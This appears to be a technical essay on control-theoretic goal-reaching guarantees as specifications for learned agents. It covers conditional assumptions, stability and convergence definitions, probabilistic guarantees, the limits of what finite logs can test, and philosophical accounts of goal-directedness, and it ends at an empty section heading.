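# Goal-Reaching Guarantees as Specifications for Learned Agents in Open Environments

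## Agents, environments and conditional guarantees

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how to steer a changing system towards a desired condition and hold it there. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and an autopilot does it for the altitude of an aircraft. For many systems, control theorists can go beyond testing a controller in trials and prove that, despite outside disturbances, it brings the system into a chosen set of conditions and, in most versions of the result, keeps it there. Such a proof is a goal-reaching guarantee.

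Reinforcement learning, which developed mainly in computer science, tackles the same problem by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score and adjusts how it acts. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) trace both fields to common mathematical roots and describe how their research practices diverged. Control researchers expect a contribution to come with a formal certificate of stability or safety, while reinforcement learning researchers look for good results on standard benchmarks.

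A benchmark score describes past runs, but the operator, the person or organisation whose goal the agent ought to serve, cares about future runs. For those, a proof seems more useful. The guarantee it establishes could even serve as a specification, a formal statement of which behaviours of an agent in its environment are acceptable. However, the proof can be correct even if the guarantee is a poor specification.

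### States, actions and feedback

An agent acts on its environment in steps. What it does at each step is its action. A disturbance is an influence on the environment that the agent does not choose, such as a gust of wind. The state is everything else about the modelled environment that affects what happens next. For a cart on a rail, the state might be position and speed, but it would not include the cart's colour.

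*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes the dynamics with a single rule that maps the current state, action and disturbance to the next state. Control theorists often write the disturbance as a separate term added to a deterministic function, while reinforcement learning researchers usually write a probability distribution over next states. The two notations are equivalent when the disturbance is random noise with a known distribution, but the control notation can also represent a disturbance whose probabilities are unknown and whose size is bounded.

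A very small system is enough to show most of what matters:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the position of a cart on a line, in metres, u is the action, b is how strongly actions move the cart, and w is the disturbance. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, is u = −0.5x. The designer assumes that b is 1, which engineers call the nominal value, and the goal is to have the cart within 0.25 metres of zero.

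With no disturbance, the position halves at each step. A cart that starts at 10 passes through 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and 0.3125, then reaches about 0.156 at step 6, which is inside the goal. Further halving keeps it there. Every cart that starts within 16 of zero also reaches the goal by step 6, since 16 divided by 2⁶ is 0.25.

The policy uses feedback, so each action depends on the cart's current position. Open-loop control computes the actions beforehand (−5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on) and applies them without checking the cart's position. If the cart starts at 10, both methods give the same result. But if somebody measured the starting point badly and the cart is really at 12, the six precomputed actions leave it at about 2.16, well outside the goal, whereas the feedback policy brings it to about 0.19. This is why Recht treats choosing a policy, rather than a list of actions, as the central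 problem under uncertainty. Feedback corrects errors that the designer never identified, provided that they show up in the observed state.

### Goals, rewards and learning

The goal set is the set of states the agent must reach and, in most versions, remain in. In the example, it is the interval |x| ≤ 0.25, so a cart at x = 10 is 9.75 away from it. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) gives less tidy examples, such as the nearly upright positions of a pendulum, a small neighbourhood around a car's destination, and the region in which a trading program's cumulative profit is positive. Its mathematics takes the goal set as given. A goal set may also ignore part of the state. For example, a delivery van has arrived whichever way it faces, so its designer can leave the heading out of the goal set's definition.

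Reinforcement learning ordinarily uses a reward, a number attached to each step, rather than a goal set, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Most methods discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total from that state onward, and a critic is a learned estimate of this value (or of the corresponding cost).

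Suppose the reward is −(x² + 2u²), undiscounted, which penalises distance from zero and effort. Under u = −0.5x, each step costs 1.5x². Because x halves each step, the cost falls to a quarter, and the total is 2x². The value of starting at 10 is therefore −200. No policy does better because, as Vernade and colleagues explain, the best policy for linear dynamics and quadratic costs is a fixed multiple of the state, and for these weights the multiple is −0.5.

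A learner could find this out without knowing b. Recht describes the standard procedure as a kind of game in which the learner fixes a policy and a number of steps, runs the policy in a simulator or on the real system, and uses the resulting trajectory and rewards to pick the next policy. With policies of the form u = −kx, setting k = 0.1 moves the cart slowly towards zero and, if the run is long enough, accumulates a cost of about 537. With k = 1, the cart jumps to zero at once, but the cost is 300, mostly for effort. Trying values in between leads the learner towards k = 0.5.

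Policies of practical interest are neural networks with far too many parameters for this sort of search, so actor-critic methods are commonly used instead. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the long-run reward that follows from each action in each state. Training alternates between adjusting the actor's parameters to make actions with high estimates more probable and updating the critic to fit the changed policy. On a finite problem, alternating these steps leads to an optimal policy if both are computed exactly, but actor-critic training approximates them from samples.

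Training may stop at a suboptimal policy, which may not reach the goal. Malaniya and colleagues point out that standard algorithms have no formal way to establish whether the policy they produce reaches the goal set. One can only run the policy and see whether it does.

The other difficulty is that even perfect training can produce a policy that never reaches the goal. If we change the reward to −(|x| + 10|u|) and set γ to 0.9, moving one metre closer to zero lowers the reward by 10 immediately and raises it by 1 at every later step. After discounting, those later gains add up to only 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The optimal policy is therefore to leave the cart at 10 for ever, although the reward is highest inside the goal set. In *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) note that the optimal policy does reach the goal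 if there is no discounting and the reward is zero for resting in the goal set and strictly negative otherwise. They add that this guarantee does not extend to the critics and policies learned in practice.

### What a guarantee is conditional on

It is tempting to say that u = −0.5x brings the cart into the goal set by step 6. As it stands this is false, or at least unproved. The calculation supports something longer:

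- *If* b = 1, w(t) = 0 at every step, the agent observes x exactly, and the cart starts within 16 of zero,
- *then* |x(t)| ≤ 0.25 at every step from the sixth onward.

Every guarantee about an agent in an environment has the form "if the environment satisfies A, the agent's behaviour satisfies G". Steady noise can keep the cart from settling at zero, and a large enough error in b can keep it from settling at all, so the guarantee needs the assumptions about both.

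Computer scientists worked out the logic of conditional guarantees for programs and circuits. *Open Systems in TLA* (2016), a paper on a formal language for describing systems, starts from the observation that nothing behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. A circuit designed for inputs of 0 and 1 may produce nonsense when a wire carries a voltage of one half, so its specification has to rule that voltage out. Lamport and Abadi (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, wrote the specification as an implication, "E implies M", where E is what the designer assumes about the environment. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, applies the idea to machine learning, where one can prove a property of a self-driving car only relative to some description of traffic, roads and pedestrians.

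*Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares conditional guarantees for control systems to a component's datasheet, which lists the output guaranteed within a stated range of temperatures and voltages. In *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021), the assumptions define a class of compatible environments, and the guarantee must hold in every one of them.

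An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. *A Logical View of Composition* notes that nobody can oblige the environment to behave correctly, but that the system's obligations are void when the environment misbehaves. If b is really 5, the cart overshoots zero by more at each step, yet the statement above still holds. An operator who accepted that statement as the specification can object to A, but not to the agent.

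The assumption A is therefore part of the specification. Narrowing A alone can also make a guarantee sound stronger. If A restricts the starting positions to within 1 of zero, the cart is in the goal set by step 2 instead of step 6, even though the policy is the same. Widening A makes the guarantee cover more situations but also makes it harder to prove. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ideally want the weakest assumptions that still suffice for the proof. But they also want the system to be able to check its assumptions while it runs, and they concede that this may require stronger ones.

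A can also concern the agent itself. The main theorem of Malaniya and colleagues covers an agent that switches between a learned policy and a fallback policy. They assume that the fallback policy already reaches the goal, and conclude that the combination inherits this property. The condition then also includes whatever the fallback policy's own proof assumed about floors, motors or weather.

Conclusions from testing are also conditional. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. One would naturally infer a failure rate of less than one per million miles, but that inference no longer holds if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A proof has the advantage here that its assumptions are written down, so people can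 dispute them.

The value of such a guarantee to an operator depends on the answers to three questions. The first is whether reaching a set captures what it means to pursue a goal, given that a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom and stays there. The second is whether the assumptions hold where the agent works. The third is what happens when the stated goal is incomplete, since operators rarely write down everything they care about. For example, a cart that comes to rest at zero has met its specification even if it hit a vase at x = 3 on the way.

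### Open environments

The assumptions are easiest to defend when the designer can list everything that matters. Researchers in robot planning call this the closed-world assumption. *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022) describes it as assuming that the agent has complete knowledge of its domain, and observes that planning systems often rely on it even though robots operate in an open world. In *Open-environment Machine Learning*, Zhou (2022) makes a similar distinction for learning in general, between settings where the important factors stay constant and settings where they may change.

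An open environment, in the sense that matters for guarantees, is one whose relevant objects, events and influences nobody can list in full before deployment. (The "open systems" of the computer scientists are something else, namely systems that take input from outside. The cart is one, and its environment is as closed as can be.)

Designers can plan for an event without knowing when it will happen. *Probabilistic Hybrid Action Models for Predicting Concurrent Percept-driven Robot Behavior* (2011) describes an office delivery robot, RHINO, that finds room A-113 closed, postpones that delivery and continues with the others. The closed door was unexpected that day, but the designers knew that doors open and close, gave the robot sensors to detect whether a door is open, and wrote a plan for both cases.

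A courier of this kind might work in the entrance hall of a public building. Its designers model the floor plan, the battery and the pedestrians, whom they treat as moving obstacles with a maximum speed. They define the goal set as the positions within a metre of the correct desk. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) reports that many of the people a robot meets in museums, shopping centres and stations don't intend to interact with it and only share the space for a few seconds. It also reports that they startle and dodge when the robot stops abruptly.

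If a visitor picks the robot up and sets it down on another floor, the assumptions no longer hold and the guarantee lapses. Suppose instead that the robot stops short, as designed, and a man who jumps aside knocks over someone on crutches. The robot then drives on and reaches the desk. Every pedestrian stayed below the maximum speed, so A held, and G held as well, because no variable in the model represents the fall. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about homes, where a robot can lose its physical protection while each component works as designed within its own scope, for instance because the safety constraint it enforces omits a relevant property of some object.

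Openness therefore differs from heavy noise. The disturbance w in the example may take an unknown value at every step, but the designer knows that it exists, where it enters the equation and what its units are. In an open environment, the designer's model may lack variables. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (2026) lists newly appearing features and unknown categories among the marks of an open environment, and *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) borrows from economics the idea of events that bear no statistical relation to anything before them. More data about w would not reveal such features, categories or events.

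Making A permissive enough to let pedestrians do anything physically possible may be unworkable. Seshia and colleagues, discussing a car in rush-hour city traffic, write that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that a model of that environment needs. They add that, even where the variables are known, a model loose enough to cover every behaviour is likely to produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless in practice.

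## Reaching a goal, staying there and stability

In the previous section, the cart entered its goal set at step 6 and stayed there. Many theorems about "reaching the goal" guarantee less. Some allow the agent to leave again, and some allow it to take decades to arrive. To distinguish these guarantees, let d(t) be the distance from the state at step t to the nearest point of the goal set, so d(t) = 0 exactly when the system is in the goal set.

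### Arriving, returning and staying

Five properties concern a single run of the system:

- *Reaching by a deadline T*: d(t) = 0 for some t ≤ T.
- *Reaching eventually*: d(t) = 0 for some t.
- *Returning infinitely often*: for every T, d(t) = 0 for some t ≥ T.
- *Convergence*, written d(t) → 0: for every r > 0 there is a T such that d(t) ≤ r at every t ≥ T.
- *Reach-and-stay*: there is a T such that d(t) = 0 at every t ≥ T.

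Suppose the cart starts at 10, with b = 1, no disturbance and the goal set |x| ≤ 0.25 as before. If it moves one metre left at every step, it reaches zero at step 10, which meets a deadline of 10, but it is at −1 a step later and never returns to the goal set. If it instead drives back and forth forever between zero and a charging point at x = 5, it returns to the goal set infinitely often but neither converges nor stays, which would be the right behaviour for a patrol robot.

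Convergence doesn't imply arrival either. Under the policy u = −0.5(x − 0.25), the cart halves its distance to the edge of the goal set at every step. The distance runs 9.75, 4.875, 2.4375 and so on but never equals zero, so the cart converges to a set that it never enters. Proving convergence to a smaller set solves this problem. A cart that converges to the point zero must eventually come within 0.25 of it and stay there, which is reach-and-stay for the interval. In *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea by enlarging the goal set by a margin h, and show that their agent enters the enlarged set after finitely many steps.

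Finitely many steps can be a lot. If the cart stands still for a billion steps and then follows u = −0.5x, it eventually reaches the goal, converges and stays there. At one step per second, however, it sets off only after nearly 32 years. Ruling out such a delay requires a deadline.

To prove that a system stays at its goal after reaching it, one usually shows that the goal set is invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Without disturbances, the interval |x| ≤ 0.25 is invariant under u = −0.5x, because each step halves the cart's distance from zero. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a set robust invariant if the system cannot leave it under any disturbance in the model. The interval is robust invariant as long as |w| ≤ 0.125, because feedback moves the cart from the edge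 to 0.125, and the largest disturbance can then push it back only to 0.25.

If w is Gaussian (bell-curve noise, which has no maximum size), the interval fails the test, and so does every other bounded set. Cao and colleagues point out that a system with additive Gaussian noise eventually leaves any bounded set with probability one. But if the standard deviation is one centimetre, a cart inside the interval needs a push of at least 12.5 standard deviations to leave it, and the probability that this happens within a billion steps is below one in 10²⁶. This cart still violates reach-and-stay, even though the cart that waits 32 years satisfies it.

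The reach-avoid property adds a condition on the route. The state must be in the goal set at some step k and outside the forbidden set at every step up to k. Cao and colleagues require this with probability at least p from every state in a chosen starting set. The property doesn't restrict what happens after step k, so a drone that delivers its parcel and then flies into a wall still satisfies it.

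In one simulated task from Malaniya and colleagues, an underwater vehicle must reach an opening at the surface, and the fallback policy can steer it there straight through a contaminated zone. Such a run succeeds at goal-reaching but would fail a reach-avoid specification with the zone as the forbidden set.

The forbidden set also has to suit the model's time steps. Suppose a designer wants the cart to miss the vase at x = 3 and forbids exactly that point. The modelled cart occupies 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, never 3, so it satisfies the specification while the real cart hits the vase. In a continuous-time model, no policy can satisfy the specification, because a cart on a rail cannot get from 10 to 0 without passing 3.

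### Stability and the region of attraction

Stability concerns how a system behaves when it starts close to its goal or is nudged slightly away from it. In the sense that goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov, a goal set is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a starting distance d(0) ≤ δ implies d(t) ≤ ε at every later time. In other words, the system stays as close to the goal as the operator wants, provided it starts close enough. A cart with its motor off satisfies this definition with δ = ε because it never moves, but it also never reaches the goal if it starts away from it.

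It is natural to assume that a system which converges from everywhere must also be stable, but this is false. Take an antenna dish that ought to point north, let θ be its angle clockwise from north in radians, and suppose that it turns, in continuous time, according to

dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ

The right-hand side is zero at north and positive everywhere else, so the dish turns clockwise from any other angle and approaches north. But if it starts just past north, it has to go almost all the way round first.

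The equation has an exact solution, in which cot(θ/2) falls by 1 per unit of time. A dish that starts 0.01 radians past north, a little over half a degree, begins with cot(θ/2) at about 200. It points due south at time 200 and gets back to within 0.01 radians of north at about time 400. If it starts at 0.001 radians, reaching south takes about ten times as long. No δ works for ε = 1 radian, since every start on the clockwise side leads through south. An operator who watched the dish settle from a few large angles would have no reason to expect that a gust of wind could send it on a full turn.

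A goal set is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every run that starts within some distance of it, however small, converges to it. This definition excludes the dish. The starting states from which the system converges make up the region of attraction, which is the whole line under u = −0.5x. Under the policy u = x³ − x, the cart's next position is x³. From 0.9 it goes to 0.729, 0.387 and 0.058, but from 1.1 it goes to 1.331, 2.358 and about 13.1. Zero is still asymptotically stable, but its region of attraction extends only from −1 to 1. Similarly, an aircraft's level flight may be asymptotically stable even if the autopilot cannot recover from a steep bank.

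Control theorists often pack stability and convergence into one inequality:

d(t) ≤ β(d(0), t)

Here β(r, t) is a class KL function, which means it is zero when r is zero, grows with r, and shrinks to zero as t increases. For the cart under u = −0.5x, β(r, t) = r/2ᵗ works. The distance never exceeds β(d(0), 0), which is small when d(0) is small, and that gives stability. The distance also converges to zero because β does as t increases. No β works for the dish, because a start at 0.01 radians leads through south, at a distance of π from north, so β(0.01, 0) would have to be at least π. The same is true of every smaller nonzero start, so β(r, 0) could not approach zero as r does, which the definition requires.

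The inequality uses the same β for every starting state, so convergence is uniform. Without uniformity, each start may have a finite arrival time while no single time limit holds for all of them, even within a small region. The dish is an example, since its tour takes longer the closer it starts to north. Osinenko and colleagues note that the agent in the CALF paper has the same limitation. The time it needs depends on the initial state, and in general no common limit exists unless the controller that its guarantee is based on is uniform.

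Because β(0, t) = 0, the inequality also implies that the goal set is invariant. The CALF paper's definition of a "uniform stabilizer" is meant to be more lenient, letting the system stray up to a distance ε₀ from the goal set even if it starts inside, as a room may cool slightly below the thermostat's range before the heater has any effect. The paper's proof, however, relies on a bound of the form d(t) ≤ β(d(0), t), which strictly speaking follows only if ε₀ is zero.

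### The probabilistic goal-reaching property

When disturbances or the policy are random, the distance may tend to zero in some runs and not in others. Osinenko and colleagues, in their 2024 agent-design paper, therefore state the goal-reaching property with a probability. For every initial state s₀,

P[ d(Sₜ) → 0 as t → ∞ ] ≥ 1 − η

where Sₜ is the random state at step t and η, which is below 1, is the permitted probability of failure.

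The arrow normally denotes convergence, but the agent-design paper and *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) use it to mean that 0 is a limit point of the distance. This means that for every tolerance r and every step T, the distance is at most r at some step after T. The cart that shuttles between zero and the charging point satisfies this condition, although the agent-design paper introduces its problem as one of "reaching (and not leaving)" the goal set. The CALF paper, which deals with systems without random disturbances, uses an ordinary limit.

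The weaker, limit-point reading has some merit. Under Gaussian noise, even the cart that leaves the interval too rarely for anyone to observe has probability zero of converging to it, because over an infinite run it leaves infinitely often. It also returns infinitely often, with probability one. So no policy for that cart has the goal-reaching property on the ordinary reading. A sensible policy does have it on the limit-point reading, but so does the shuttling cart.

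In the 2026 wrapper paper, Malaniya and colleagues describe convergence as reaching the goal set and remaining there. Their formal definition is slightly weaker. They acknowledge that it is "intentionally asymptotic" and does not require the system to enter the goal set in finite time, so the cart that creeps up to the edge of the interval satisfies it from that start.

The inequality has to hold from every initial state, so the allowance η does not cover an occasional disaster, such as a courier robot falling down the stairs and breaking in one run out of a hundred. Lying broken at the foot of the stairs is also a possible initial state, and from there the robot has no chance of reaching the desk.

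For a policy that doesn't change over time, the allowance has no effect. Suppose such a policy succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state. Its chance of success given the run so far then never falls below 0.99. By Lévy's zero-one law, this chance tends to 1 in runs that succeed and to 0 in runs that fail, so the probability of failure is 0. Every η below 1 is therefore equivalent to η = 0, on either reading of the arrow. A designer who wants to state a real risk of 1% has to limit the starting states, as Cao and colleagues do for reach-avoid, or leave broken robots out of the model.

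The uniform version of the property replaces the arrow with a bound by β. *Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the distance stays below β(d(0), t) at all steps of the run. The allowance ε matters in this version because a run can break the bound and still reach the goal later. It also matters that the probability applies to all steps jointly. If each step satisfied the bound with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 500-step run would satisfy it throughout with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. The corresponding formula in the agent-design paper doesn't specify whether the probability applies to the whole run or to each step.

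The wrapper paper's main uniform property instead bounds the average distance: E[d(Sₜ)] ≤ β(d(s₀), t). An average of one centimetre could mean that every run is a centimetre off, or that one run in a thousand is ten metres off. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of being at least r away at step t by β(d(s₀), t)/r. This bound applies to each step separately, so small chances of an excursion at each step can still add up to endless excursions over a whole run. Malaniya and colleagues therefore assume that the sum of β over all steps is finite, which lets them show that the system enters a neighbourhood of the goal set and remains there.

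The average version also has a strong hidden requirement that a policy never leave the goal set once inside. When the start is inside the set, β is zero, so the average distance must be zero. Distances can't be negative, so their average is zero only if practically all of them are zero. No policy for the cart with Gaussian noise can meet this requirement.

### What a finite record can show

Computer scientists distinguish two basic kinds of properties of runs. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and if a run violates it, some finite part of the run proves the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines this formally as the requirement that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies the property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property of runs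 is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Reach-avoid, for example, combines "no forbidden state before arrival" with "arrival at some point". Lecture slides on Alpern and Schneider's work, also titled *Defining Liveness*, split "until" in the same way.

Reaching eventually is a liveness property, so no finite observation refutes it. If a delivery robot is standing in a corridor after a hundred days, its vendor can truthfully reply that it has not arrived yet. Some of the other properties are worse off, because no finite record can confirm them either:

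| Property of a single run | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal set by step T | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches it eventually | No | Yes |
| Returns infinitely often | No | No |
| Converges, or reaches and stays | No | No |
| Reach-avoid | Yes, by entering the forbidden set first | Yes |
| Never leaves an invariant set | Yes | No |
| d(t) ≤ β(d(0), t) for a specified β | Yes | No |

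The table assumes that the auditor has only the record. An auditor who also knows how the system works can sometimes conclude more. If the policy and environment are deterministic and the complete state repeats outside the goal set, the system is in a loop and will never reach the goal. This seldom helps with a robot among people, because the auditor sees only part of the state and the complete state never repeats exactly.

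To assess a promise of eventual arrival, an auditor therefore has to examine the proof and its assumptions. Logs can show that the robot has been slow, but not that it has broken the promise, so an error in the proof or a false assumption about the building may never be detected as a violation, however long the robot operates.

Adding a deadline turns reaching a goal into a safety property. If the robot must reach the desk within 20 minutes and is still in the corridor after 21, it has violated the property. If the promise is that 99% of runs meet the deadline, a single failure does not disprove it, but the operator can test it over many runs. About 300 randomly chosen runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 99% at the 95% confidence level. After only 100 such runs, a failure rate of nearly 3% is still compatible with the results. Random sampling supports a claim about typical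 starts but provides little information about the worst one.

Experiments measure deadline properties even when the theorem has no deadline. In the wrapper paper, pendulum episodes end after 200 steps (10 seconds) and underwater episodes after at most 1,500 steps (30 seconds). Malaniya and colleagues tested the switching agent in four environments, with four levels of noise added to its critic, and it reached the goal in all 100 trials of every combination. These results are good evidence about runs of the tested length, but they don't establish whether the theorem's guarantee holds. A controller that let the pendulum drop at step 201 and never raised it again would violate the guarantee, yet it could pass every pendulum trial. The guarantee could also hold for a controller that fails every trial because it waits a billion steps before moving to the goal.

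The same paper also has results that give a number of steps and a lower bound on the probability that the agent has by then entered a chosen neighbourhood of the goal set, or settled in it for good. Calculating these requires knowing β. A proof that some β exists sets no deadline, since even the cart that waits 32 years has a β, one that hardly falls during the first billion steps. An auditor also can't use records of runs that started outside the goal set to disprove that some β exists, because a larger β would fit those records.

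A known β gives a deadline for each starting distance and tolerance. With β(r, t) = r/2ᵗ, a cart that starts 10 metres from zero is within a centimetre of it by step 10, since 10/2¹⁰ is just under 0.01. Deadlines that depend on the starting distance are often more useful than a single deadline for all starts, which may be impossible to meet. For example, a cart with a top speed of one metre per step cannot cover a kilometre in 100 steps under any policy.

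The properties about staying and returning also have testable versions. The operator can require the system to be in the goal set at every step from 10 to 10,000, instead of forever. For a patrol robot, the requirement to visit the entrance "infinitely often" can become "never away from the entrance for more than 20 minutes". This still covers an unlimited period of operation, and the operator can detect every violation from the log as soon as the 20 minutes are over.

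Guarantees with deadlines are harder to prove, though, and they can rule out good behaviour. A courier that stops to let an ambulance crew through may arrive late, and a designer who has to guarantee arrival within 20 minutes may make the courier drive faster through the crowd. The operator has to decide which delays are acceptable and write them into the specification before asking for the guarantee.

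## When reaching a set counts as pursuing a goal

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point inside, and rolls back if somebody pushes it away. The bottom of the bowl is asymptotically stable by the definitions in the previous section. A courier robot that finds the desk from anywhere in a building can satisfy the same definition. Most people would say that the robot pursues a goal and the marble doesn't, so the definition must omit part of what they mean by pursuing a goal.

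The case for naming a goal set as a way of telling an agent what to pursue rests on an argument in three steps:

1. A system that pursues a goal tends to reach some target from many starting points, despite perturbations.
2. Any system that tends to do this pursues a goal.
3. Therefore, whoever names the target set has specified the goal.

### Purpose as feedback

Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the purposes of things, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Teleology later fell into disrepute because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to rescue the idea by tying purpose to observable behaviour. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it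 to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the system reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its hands are not moving towards a final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. They concede that the definition is vague, but they add two requirements. The system must supply the energy for its own behaviour, and it must use negative feedback, meaning that signals from the goal reduce its error.

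The energy requirement excludes the marble, since whoever lifted it to the rim supplied the energy. The feedback requirement excludes it less clearly, because in a rounded bowl the push towards the bottom gets stronger as the marble gets further from it, and the cart's policy u = −0.5x works the same way.

The 1943 paper also gives a good counterexample to the first step of the argument. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, swings his hand in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. He has a goal by any ordinary standard, but he doesn't reach it. An operator can accept this objection because a specification concerns what the agent achieves, not just what it tries to achieve.

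Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), made the phrase "despite perturbations" more exact by defining directive correlation. Suppose an aircraft's present position c influences both its position e a few seconds later and the direction r in which a gunner aims. The shell hits only if r matches e. The aim and the flight are directively correlated with respect to a hit if r and e both vary with c over some range and r matches e throughout that range. The definition excludes a gun that happens to point the right way once. It also excludes a shell so large that it would destroy the aircraft wherever the gunner aimed, because it requires that a mismatched aim would have failed.

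In lectures published in 1977, Ernest Nagel described two marks of goal-directed systems. Plasticity is the ability to reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistence is the ability to compensate for disturbances. The marble appears to have both, but Nagel excluded it by requiring the variables involved to be independent, so that the value of one doesn't fix the value of another at the same moment. The marble fails this requirement because its displacement fixes the force that pushes it back, whereas a drop in the water content of someone's blood doesn't by itself fix what the kidneys do.

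The cart shows how hard this condition is to apply. With u = −0.5x installed, the cart's displacement also determines the force. The motor could have exerted a different force at the same position only if someone had installed a different policy, but someone could also have made the bowl a different shape. The difference seems to be that a policy is easier to change than the shape of a bowl.

Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that the object of a goal may not exist. Explorers have searched purposefully for cities that were never there, so their behaviour could not have been correlated with those cities. He also objected that the same behaviour fits many goals, which is a problem for the third step of the argument. A system that converges to a set also converges to every set that contains it. A courier that reaches the desk also reaches the ground floor and, if a radiator stands beside the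 desk, the warmest spot in the hall. If the desk was beside the radiator throughout training, the courier may have learned to look for warmth, and its runs would meet the specification until somebody moved the desk.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a modern version of the same approach. He considers a physically closed system that contains both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. It is an *optimizing system* if

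- it tends to evolve towards some set of configurations, the target configuration set,
- it does so from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and
- it still tends towards the same target set after perturbations.

A configuration here is a complete physical arrangement, so the target set is a goal set for the agent and environment together. For a deterministic system, the last clause follows from the others whenever the perturbation leaves the system inside the basin. The clause is useful because it makes the reader ask which perturbations leave the system there.

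Flint counts the ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. It recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but if somebody turned it into a cube, it would no longer roll down. House building, another of his examples, is far more robust. Builders, materials, food and a blueprint are in a sealed chamber, and if an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. Bouncing billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify either, because although the water stays inside, nothing would bring back molecules that were outside.

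Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems, so the definition doesn't support the claim that everything that robustly reaches a target has a goal. He counts a tree as an optimizing system because it grows back after losing a branch, but he doesn't count it as a goal-directed agent.

This distinction matters when the operator adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If somebody builds a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there without the robot, but a capable robot lifts it over. If the model has no barriers, the guarantee can be the same with or without the robot. An operator who cares about the ball's position would prefer the system with the robot because it copes with events outside the model, but the guarantee doesn't reflect this advantage. The robot also adds new ways to fail. For example, a tiny change to its memory could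 make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

### How small, and compared with what

The target set has to be smaller than the basin, and Flint uses this condition to exclude rising entropy. The universe drifts towards disorder from almost any starting point, but nearly all possible configurations of matter are already disordered. The target is therefore almost as large as the basin, so he calls the universe at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

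Whether a target set is small depends on how we count states. Suppose that 100 gas molecules start in the left half of a box, and the target is any arrangement with between 40 and 60 of them on the left. The gas spreads out, and if someone pushes it back, it spreads out again. The target contains about 96% of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign molecules to halves, so it is not small. But if we describe the box only by the number of molecules on the left, the target contains just 21 of 101 possible values, and the gas looks like an optimizing system.

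Flint insists on physical configurations of the whole closed system, which would mean counting arrangements of atoms. But then the ball fails as well, because its target is not small. When a 100-gram ball rolls down one metre and comes to rest, its energy turns into heat, which the atoms of the ground can share in enormously many ways. At room temperature, standard thermodynamics implies that the atomic arrangements with the ball at rest at the bottom outnumber those with it at rest on the slope by a factor with about 10²⁰ digits. The builders have the same problem, because they turn food into heat. The target is small only if we count the positions of balls and bricks and ignore the heat. Letting the heat escape would make the target small again, but the system would no longer be closed.

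Even for positions alone, size depends on the choice of coordinates. The cart's goal set |x| ≤ 0.25 is 1/64 the size of the starting range |x| ≤ 16, a reduction of 6 bits (six halvings). If an engineer records x³ instead of x, the same two sets differ in size by a factor of 64³, or 18 bits.

Another approach compares the outcome with what would have happened anyway. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, as Flint reports, measures optimization by how unlikely it is that a configuration at least as good, by the agent's preferences, would arise spontaneously. This is useful because a courier deserves little credit for reaching the desk if a conveyor belt would have carried it there. But the comparison requires a baseline. If the cart starts at a random point between −16 and 16, it has a 1 in 64 chance of being in the goal set with its motor off, but a motor that exerts random forces would give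 a different figure. Switching off the agent isn't an available baseline for the marble, which has no agent to switch off.

The target must also be chosen before the outcome is known. *Defining optimization* notes that one could otherwise say a system was optimizing for whatever exact outcome its trajectory produced, although the essay doesn't regard this as a serious challenge. Requiring the system to reach the same target from many starting points rules out most such cases, but it still admits simple attractors like the marble, which the essay calls "boring optimization".

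### An agent as a map from goals to actions

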